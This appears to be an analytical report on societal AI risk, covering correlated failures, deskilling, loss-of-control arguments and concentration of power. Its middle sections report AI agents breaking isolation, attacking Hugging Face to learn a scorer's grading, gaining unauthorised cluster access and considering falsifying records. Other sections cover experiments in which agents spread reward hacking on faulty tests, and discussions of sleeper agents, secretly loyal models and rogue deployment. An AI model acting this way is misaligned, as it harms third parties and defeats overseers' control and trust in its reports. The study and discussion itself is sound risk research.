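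In a simulated market, AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. But when every AI trader received the same false commentary, which claimed the asset was worth 25 to 30 percent less than its true value, the price ended up five to seven times as far from that value as in the baseline. So the traders' similarity steadied the market in normal times but made mispricing much worse when their shared information was wrong. The result is less alarming because the commentary included an instruction to use the lower estimate, and nobody tested how people would have reacted to it.

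Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against assuming that algorithmic monoculture is bad just because planting one crop everywhere is. They doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes people more likely to be shut out of every opportunity. But they are writing about decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and criminal justice. The crop comparison fits a power grid better, since the main worry there is that everything fails at once.

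Shared misjudgements may be more dangerous than outages in that they are harder to detect. People notice within minutes when a service stops working, but if several AI systems give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation.

### Do people lose the skills they would need?

If AI systems fail together, people can take over only if they still know how. The best-known evidence that they might not comes from colonoscopy, where AI can point out possible growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of Polish clinics that had introduced such a tool. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before the tool was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre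 Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors could have influenced the result. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out, for example, a change in which patients were examined without AI.

A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

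| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

With adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The trial was large enough to provide evidence against a fall among experienced doctors as large as the one in the Polish study. That fall amounts to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside the range consistent with the Norwegian data (0.76 to 1.12).

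However, the Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill at finding small growths, because it left out those under 5 millimetres, and AI helps most with small ones. The experienced doctors also did no better with AI than without it, and may never have come to rely on it. Still, the two studies together give little support to the idea that people quickly forget how to do their jobs. The inexperienced doctors' results are discouraging in a different way, because they did better while the AI was on but showed no clear lasting improvement.

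The bigger danger may be that people never learn the skills. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that AI output can look so much like skilled work that managers think they no longer need the skill. They then hire fewer of the beginners who would have become experts. The company keeps producing as much as before but loses the people who know why its systems work, and it may not notice the loss until something breaks.

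Rohde's paper is theoretical, and some of its evidence is out of date. It relies partly on a 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19 percent, and the tools are much better now. Better AI weakens his claim that managers are fooling themselves, because it can do more of the work, but it strengthens the worry about dependence. If AGI could do nearly all cognitive work, employers would have much less reason to train people who could take over from it.

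### Reasons to expect less fragility

Automation often makes services safer, so avoiding it can also do harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. With AI support, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and spent 44 percent less effort reading scans. No more cancers surfaced between screenings than under the standard method. Sánchez also reports experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. A hospital has to weigh the harm AI does when it fails against its usual benefits.

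Hospitals and other safety-critical services also tend to adopt AI slowly, which gives them time to find its weaknesses. And governments can require backups, which addresses Manheim's point that companies underspend on reliability. Many hospitals must have emergency generators, and airline pilots must regularly show that they can handle emergencies. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function.

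The research on shared errors suggests that these rules should ask for backups that are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the main AI system. A second AI model from a different company would protect a hospital from one company's outage, but less well from mistakes that most models make. Simple rule-based software, or staff who regularly practise working without AI, would be more likely to fail for different reasons. However, such backups are expensive and seem wasteful until somebody needs them.

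Past outages have also been short. CrowdStrike said 97 percent of the affected machines were working again within a week, and Amazon restored its service within a day. On April 28, 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity, and engineers had restored nearly all of it by the next morning, partly by drawing power from France and Morocco. In each case, though, the repairs depended on people who knew how to make them and on other places or systems that still worked, and there could be fewer of both as more of society comes to depend on the same AI.

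### Could dependence alone make society high-risk?

An outage would become a catastrophe only if it stopped essential services across much of the world, lasted until food, water or medicine ran out, and left too few people able to restart those services. No outage has come close. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even very widespread disruption is not the same as permanent collapse. A society's failure to recover so far doesn't show that it never will.

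Dependence is most worrying when AI both runs essential services and repairs them. A flaw could then disable a service and the AI that repairs it together. People would have to relearn the work during the emergency, perhaps without the communications and computers they would normally learn from. This could happen without any attack, so dependence alone could in principle make society fragile. But that would require nearly every country to rely on the same few systems and abandon its fallbacks, and a single serious but survivable failure would give them all a strong reason to stop.

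Dependence seems more likely to make other shocks worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a major shock, such as a war, a pandemic or a huge cyberattack, happens once every 50 years, and 1 in 1,000 of these shocks becomes a catastrophe. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 50,000. If society lost skills and backups, and 1 shock in 20 became a catastrophe as a result, the yearly chance would be 1 in 1,000, fifty times higher, even if shocks were no more common. Shocks might also become more common, because an attacker who found a flaw in a widely used model could choose when to exploit it.

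Dependence may therefore affect how long the danger lasts more than whether it begins. A government can order hospitals to keep manual procedures, but it takes years to train doctors and engineers who can follow them, and few people may be left to teach them. In the meantime, a hospital that can't function without its AI system can't safely switch it off, even if the system is doing something nobody wants.

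## Does handing control to AI systems lead to losing it?

A hospital that cannot safely switch off its AI system has already lost some control over it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues argue that something similar will probably happen to society as a whole. They make the most explicit case that society can hardly avoid becoming vulnerable to AI. Their argument is strongest on why people will hand over control and weakest on how much harm would follow.

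### The Apollo Research argument

The argument starts from two trends. AI systems keep getting better at many skills, including some that would help them escape control, such as deception and hacking. People also have more and more to gain from using AI, and letting it do more, in important areas such as armed forces, power grids and AI research.

Stix and colleagues distinguish between a system's "affordances", which are the tools and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and its "permissions", which are what people authorise it to do with them. An assistant that can open a social media site but may not post there has the affordance without the permission. They recommend limiting both to what a task requires. They expect this to get harder, because every restriction makes a system less useful and rivals may drop their own restrictions. Very capable systems might also persuade people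 to give them more access.

Society could therefore reach the state of vulnerability in two ways. People might give a system everything it needs to cause a loss of control, or the system might take what it lacks by exploiting weaknesses in its restrictions. Misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from what people intended, could then trigger the loss of control. So could a "pure malfunction", in which the system simply goes wrong. For example, when users asked two early OpenAI models about a rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could rule out every such fault in advance.

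From there, loss of control either happens eventually or never happens. Stix and colleagues consider it highly improbable that it never happens, which would require AI systems to run without a triggering fault for as long as people use them. If it does happen, it happens immediately or is "suspended" for a time, perhaps because safeguards are holding. The same possibilities arise again whenever a system's abilities, uses or permissions change. They conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless somebody can guarantee that no trigger will occur.

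### Three degrees of loss of control

How alarming this is depends on what counts as losing control. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They use three categories:

| Degree | Damage | Can people contain it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below about $1.4 billion | Yes, fairly easily | A coding system deletes a company's database after being told to change nothing |
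| Bounded loss of control | Above that, but short of an existential catastrophe | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl |
| Strict loss of control | Total and permanent | No | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and is adjusted for inflation. Deviations fall below it, so Stix and colleagues do not count them as loss of control. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four ended in extinction.

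Stix and colleagues put the cost of extinction at about $550 trillion, nearly 400,000 times their threshold for loss of control. Even if they are right that society will almost certainly lose control at some point, the event could be an expensive accident that most of the world hardly notices. They also leave out disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, because its effects are too uncertain for their method. This report counts a lasting loss of political control as a catastrophe, so their categories miss one of the main forms a catastrophe could take.

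We can also learn little from the scenarios about which losses of control would last. Stix and colleagues wanted to rate severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop) separately, but they used the same cost estimate for both.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The early steps of the argument are plausible because AI is improving quickly and businesses already let agents write and run code with little supervision. The later steps are much weaker.

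Stix and colleagues rely heavily on the difficulty of proving safety in advance. Because nobody could rule out a malfunction beforehand, they apply the precautionary principle and assume that loss of control will eventually happen. That may be sensible planning, but it is not evidence about what will happen. Nobody can prove that a particular bridge will never collapse, and most bridges never do. "Eventually" could also mean five years or five thousand. Whether small risks must add up to near certainty depends on whether they shrink over time.

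The comparison with dice leaves out the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems in important roles seriously malfunction 1,000 times a year, and that 1 malfunction in 10 million becomes a catastrophe. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 100,000 became a catastrophe, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 100 with the same number of malfunctions. Whether society becomes high-risk therefore depends on both how often malfunctions happen and how often they escalate. The Apollo Research argument is mostly about how hard malfunctions are to prevent.

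Part of the conclusion is also built into the definition. In a state of vulnerability, a trigger is enough to cause a loss of control, so if one occurs and people stay in control, society was not in that state. The last step of the argument therefore follows from the definition, but the earlier claim that society will reach this state becomes much harder to establish, because it requires showing that the safeguards in place would fail.

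In a summary on Apollo Research's website, Stix and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a single trigger "could realistically" cause a loss of control. Society could reach that state much more easily, but many triggers might then do little harm. The argument can show that disaster is close to unavoidable only if the state it describes is both hard to avoid and very likely to end badly. Neither definition clearly meets both conditions.

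Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar complaint about the wider field in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers that found many bold claims with little support. They warn against "if and then" scenarios, which quickly turn a speculative possibility into something society must act on. They want researchers to study how AI is built into society rather than the worst it could do. Stix and colleagues do much of this when they discuss affordances and permissions, but the criticism of "if and then" scenarios could apply to their branching futures. The review covers only papers found in September 2024, long before the most relevant evidence about AI agents appeared.

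### What people need to stay in control

Another way to judge the danger is to ask what people want to be able to do, rather than what AI might do. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not certain to come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. They think this requires four things:

- People can set goals and change them.
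- They can notice what is happening, decide what to do and act on it.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The people and systems working for them pursue compatible goals.

On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence might no longer reach reliable verdicts, even though people still ran it.

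People can also keep formal control without exercising it. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with an offensive slogan that an AI tool had reportedly generated. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and none raised the historical problem. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval. Human approval of an AI system's work is a weak safeguard if the approver does not look at it.

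Chin and colleagues stress that losing control at one level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. Even then, the passengers would probably have survived with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation. The payments company Klarna recovered more easily. It reported that an AI system was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but service got much worse in unusual cases, and its chief executive promised to hire people again.

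A malfunction is most likely to escalate dangerously when it also disables the people or systems that would correct it, or when nobody has kept an alternative. Klarna could recover because it could still hire people who knew how to do the job.

Chin and colleagues worry that many separate decisions to delegate, each of them reasonable, could gradually leave humanity unable to choose its own future. Stix and colleagues consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction. Their argument would not cover this danger, because AI systems could do exactly what each organisation asked and still leave the public with very little say.

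### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack.

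Many of the agents had test tasks they could not complete legitimately and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that this was unethical and outside their task. They joined the attack because they expected it to help them cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

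This is strong evidence that triggers occur. The agents were assigned to break into test programs, each through one specified flaw, and their tasks did not include attacking Hugging Face. They sent each other requests and assignments on a shared message board, and may have treated these as instructions. They also gained access that nobody had meant to give them, which is one of the two routes to a state of vulnerability that Stix and colleagues describe. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in, so assuming that agents fail independently would badly underestimate the chance of a large failure.

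The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Its known damage probably makes it only a Deviation. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Where the investigators saw agents reasoning about falsifying their records, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

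But people contained the attack less easily than the modest damage might suggest. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped at once on July 12, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's alarm went off only on July 19, after other agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more pessimistic than the joint report. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes her as writing that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She knows the evidence unusually well, but this is a personal impression, and the remaining steps could be much harder than those the agents managed. A reader commenting on her post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* thinks she expects agents to become capable of a "rogue deployment", in which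 they run without people's knowledge, within the next six months, but does not expect a takeover that soon.

A small rogue deployment may have been possible before the attack. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.

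### Does misconduct spread between agents?

The attack does not show how much the agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion.

Experiments can separate influence from an agent's prior inclination by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault.

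Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The network comparison is harder to interpret because, after the start, the spread of cheating determined which agents had cheating neighbours.

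When an AI reviewer checked the work, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still went on to cheat. A safeguard that blocks a bad action may therefore fail to stop other agents from trying it.

Other results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In the networks, warnings from honest agents limited cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

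Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. But cheating can also start on its own. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

A group of agents can also partly police itself. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. But only 14 percent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

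The spread of misconduct matters for the Apollo Research argument because it can turn one small failure into hundreds. Safeguards that could contain one faulty agent might not contain that many. But cheating on a programming test is much less serious than seizing a power grid, and the experiments did not test whether agents would copy each other in doing something that could kill people.

### Can people keep the danger suspended?

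Stix and colleagues write that the outcomes they fear are "not yet set in stone", and their first recommendation is to avoid or delay the state of vulnerability. They would reject some uses of AI, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. If society reaches that state anyway, they want it to hold off loss of control permanently, which would take thorough testing of systems before use, limits on what they can affect, constant monitoring and emergency plans.

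This recommendation fits poorly with their definitions. They define suspended loss of control as something that will happen but has not happened yet, so nobody could suspend it forever. If safeguards can hold it off indefinitely, a state of vulnerability need not end in disaster. The argument is then better read as a warning about what will happen if safeguards are inadequate.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether safeguards would be adequate. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when given no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two, so simple measures can work very well. But OpenAI took eight days to notice that hundreds of its agents had joined an attack on another company.

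Better monitoring may also require people to delegate more. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers did not notice the agents lying about their findings, but were not confident that they would have. Such monitoring could fail together with the systems it watches if both have the same flaw.

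Chin and colleagues suggest giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and taking some back when it performs worse than whatever it replaced. That seems sensible, and Klarna did roughly this after its mistake. This approach works only if an organisation notices the problem in time and still has the staff and methods to go back. The precautions would also have to be very widespread, because agents that escaped from one careless company could attack others, as happened to Hugging Face.

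## Does keeping AGI in a few hands reduce the danger?

Keeping AGI in a few hands reduces the danger from carelessness and misuse. If fewer companies have agents that can attack other companies, it's less likely that one of those companies will be careless. And most would-be killers can't use a capability that only three laboratories hold. But concentration also gives a few people more power over everyone else, and some researchers think that this could make society high-risk by itself.

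### The unilateralist's curse

If each holder of a dangerous AI system independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of *N* holders does so that year is 1 − 0.99^*N*. That is 4.9 percent for five holders, 18 percent for twenty and 63 percent for a hundred.

The holders don't have to be malicious, or even unusually careless, to cause harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine people who care only about the common good. Each can take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery, and does so if it seems beneficial, but their estimates of its value contain random errors. If the step is actually harmful, one person who badly overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. This problem,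 the unilateralist's curse, resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much.

In the model, people's errors in estimating the step's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16 percent chance of thinking the step worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent.

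Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought wild European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Another of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew how it worked until the late 1970s, when staff at the magazine *The Progressive* figured out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

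The decision to publish an AI system's weights fits the model well, because it is irreversible and one company can make it for everyone. If ten companies had each built an AGI and nine thought publishing the weights was too dangerous, the tenth could still publish its own.

Having fewer holders of AGI helps only if each stays as careful as before. A single holder with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe is about as dangerous as five holders with a 1 percent chance each. A company without rivals could spend more time on safety, but nobody else would be able to check its work.

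### Bostrom's two remedies

Limiting the number of holders doesn't help once a technology has spread. Bostrom considers what a civilisation could do if it invented a technology that would by default destroy it, and everyone already had access to it. He argues that slowing dangerous research and changing people's motives would help somewhat, but that a general solution would require both preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group from using the technology destructively, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.

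Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI classifies the wearer's activity and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of global GDP.

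Global governance would have to cover states that refused to take part. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that protected its citizens' privacy by rejecting surveillance would endanger everyone else, much as a failed state can by sheltering pirates and terrorists. Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough for this narrow purpose.

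He doubts that governments could wait until they saw the danger before building a surveillance system. The system would take years to build, but a blogger might explain how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving only days or hours to respond. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

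Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a regime captured by a bad enough ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He adds that better control within states could make wars between them more likely. Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis is one more reason to want these powers, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

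That modest claim seems right, but the remedies would replace a danger from millions of people with a danger from whoever runs the monitoring stations. Society would be safer overall only if those people and all their successors could be trusted for as long as the technology existed.

### How a small group could seize power

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and soldiers often refuse to take part in coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. They have in mind systems well beyond AGI, which outperform the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers.

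A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve little. Alternatively, once AI does most of a company's research, the chief executive could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to them. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and an army might eventually buy one. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them, but only as demonstrations.

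The third danger is that a few people could end up with much better AI than anyone else. This could happen because the cost of leading models keeps rising, a government might merge the leading projects for security, and AI that improves itself could turn a short lead into a huge one. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the four months after AI takes over AI research. In that case, a rival four months behind would be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

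Making AI do what people intend does not solve this problem, since somebody planning a coup would want a perfectly obedient army. The resulting regime might also be unusually hard to remove, because its leaders could replace even their closest allies with AI. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such leaders could stay in power indefinitely.

Davidson and colleagues call the risk of a coup "alarmingly high" but give no probability, and they make no claim about how many leaders would attempt one. A coup in one country, however terrible for the people living there, would be a catastrophe in the sense used here only if it permanently took political control away from most of humanity. They think that could happen after a coup in the country with the best AI, if its lead let it dominate all the others. Several things would have to go wrong in succession. Davidson and colleagues believe precautions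 could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough.

The unilateralist's curse applies here too, but in reverse. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that society benefits when the bosses of a criminal cartel find it hard to cooperate, because any one of them can then wreck the cartel, and that deferring to his peers would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. A plot that needs hundreds of people is vulnerable to any one of them with a conscience, so plotters would be much safer if they needed only five people and a million loyal AI agents.

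### When nobody needs people's work

Ordinary people could lose most of their influence even without a coup. Carvalho points out that owners of capital have always needed workers. After the industrial revolution brought the threat of socialist uprisings, every advanced economy built a welfare state. If AGI and capable robots could do the work, the wealthy and powerful would have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and little reason to support a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as a worst case rather than a prediction.

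In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that doesn't require anybody to want power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. A government that taxes its citizens' work needs them to be healthy, educated and fairly cooperative, but one funded by taxes from AI companies would not.

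Companies would hand work and decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that did. The companies that gained most could then pay for lobbying and advertising against any law meant to protect human jobs, so people who had lost economic power would lose political power too. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable, perhaps even rich, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be permanent, and write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing it.

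*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because AI companies need customers, reliable electricity, chip factories and enough political order to protect all three. If most people lost their incomes, some of these might fail, and voters would probably rebel while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI businesses might increasingly buy from each other, but such an economy would take time to build.

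Oil-rich countries are a rough test of the claim about taxes. The Saudi government relies largely on oil revenue and gives its citizens little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on taxing people's work. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, police and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need its citizens for anything.

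Spreading AGI widely would not prevent this kind of disempowerment. Carvalho considers a future in which anyone can run AGI cheaply. Every state could then have its own system, so the leading companies could no longer threaten a country by cutting off its access. But employers could also run AGI cheaply, so in his account the breakdown of democratic institutions doesn't depend on AI companies being protected from competition.

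### One holder's mistakes

A single holder of AGI can do enormous damage without seizing power or intending harm. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which only the tallest person able to take an action may decide whether to take it. The rule removes the unilateralist's curse, because adding more people no longer makes action more likely, but it does nothing to correct the tallest person's mistakes.

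We can use their model to compare ways of deciding. Suppose there are five holders, and that a harmful project has a true value of −1 and a beneficial one +1.

| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any holder can act alone | 58% | 99.99% |
| One holder decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

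One decision-maker is much safer than five who can each act alone, but a majority vote is better than either. Requiring everyone to agree protects best against harmful projects, but it also blocks more than half of the good ones. That could be dangerous if a blocked project were a vaccine or a defence against somebody else's AI.

These figures hold only if the five make mistakes independently. If they all took advice from similar AI models, they would often be wrong together and the vote would help less. All five must also accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a country that joins a vote on geoengineering but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome, and they leave open whether the others should let it vote.

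Davidson and colleagues warn that a government that bought all its AI from one project would also risk a common-mode failure, in which the same flaw makes all its systems fail together. They add that if that project were far ahead of others, no outsider would know enough to audit it.

### Too strong a state, or too weak

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to describe the dilemma between spreading AGI widely and controlling it tightly. They argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where neither the state nor society overpowers the other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor towards either a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everybody or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to private groups with AGI of their own.

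They trace part of the danger to ordinary administration. Officials use their own judgement in many small decisions, such as whether to pursue a case. If AI made those decisions, a government could apply its policies far more consistently, which would be good or terrible depending on the policies.

Better software doesn't automatically make a state more capable. Bullock and colleagues mention a field evaluation in which a model flagged companies as fraudulent, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. The tax department still responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. So both kinds of Leviathan may take longer to arrive than the technology would allow.

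Kapoor and Narayanan object to nonproliferation partly because it concentrates power in the few organisations that are still allowed to have the technology. This objection is strongest against permanent limits on general-purpose AI and weaker against limits on a few narrow skills. Keeping a model's knowledge of pathogens from the public gives its developer little political power, whereas exclusive use of an AI that is the world's best military strategist could give the developer a great deal. The dilemma is therefore less severe if governments can regulate these capabilities separately, which is hard when one model has all of them.

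### How concentrated AI is in late 2026

Advanced AI is already concentrated in a few companies, most of them American. The gap in computing power between the United States and China is especially large. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. That would give Colossus 2 the power of about 1.2 million H100s.

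Horinger now has about as much computing power as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then. By early 2028 Horinger should reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s, which is still less than the largest data centre had in February 2025.

China also makes far fewer advanced chips. Huawei is short of the high-bandwidth memory they require. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

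Spending is similarly uneven. Fortune reported in October 2026 that capital budgets for the year were about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Not all of that money goes to AI, but Amazon's budget alone would pay for more than thirty sites like Horinger.

No single company dominates, though. Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each had the largest data centre at some point since 2024. Developers don't need to own a data centre either, since Anthropic uses Colossus 1, an older SpaceX one. The leading developers also tend to match each other's models quickly, as OpenAI did within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos.

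Davidson and colleagues consider the risk of a coup much higher with one dominant project than with several, so having several offers some protection. That protection might not last if AI research sped up enough for one company to get far ahead of the others. Forethought's working note *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists several possibilities for what could follow the first AGI, including one in which not much happens because progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up.

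### Several holders and staged access

Davidson and colleagues propose a middle course. They would almost never let one person or organisation have sole use of a dangerous capability, but they wouldn't release every capability to the public either. How widely to share depends on what the capability can do:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
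| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, and others later |
| AI research | Employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy | Usually everyone, and otherwise at least auditors, all political parties and some foreign governments |

They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup. They advise against merging the leading projects unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government did merge them, they say, courts and legislators should oversee the merged project, and several companies should be licensed to sell what it produced.

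Some invented numbers help show how much a middle course could achieve. Suppose each holder has a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe through misuse or carelessness. Suppose also that the yearly chance of somebody permanently seizing power is 4 percent with one holder and halves whenever the number of holders doubles, because the holders keep each other in check.

| Holders | Misuse or carelessness | Seizure of power | Either |
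|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.04% | 9.6% |

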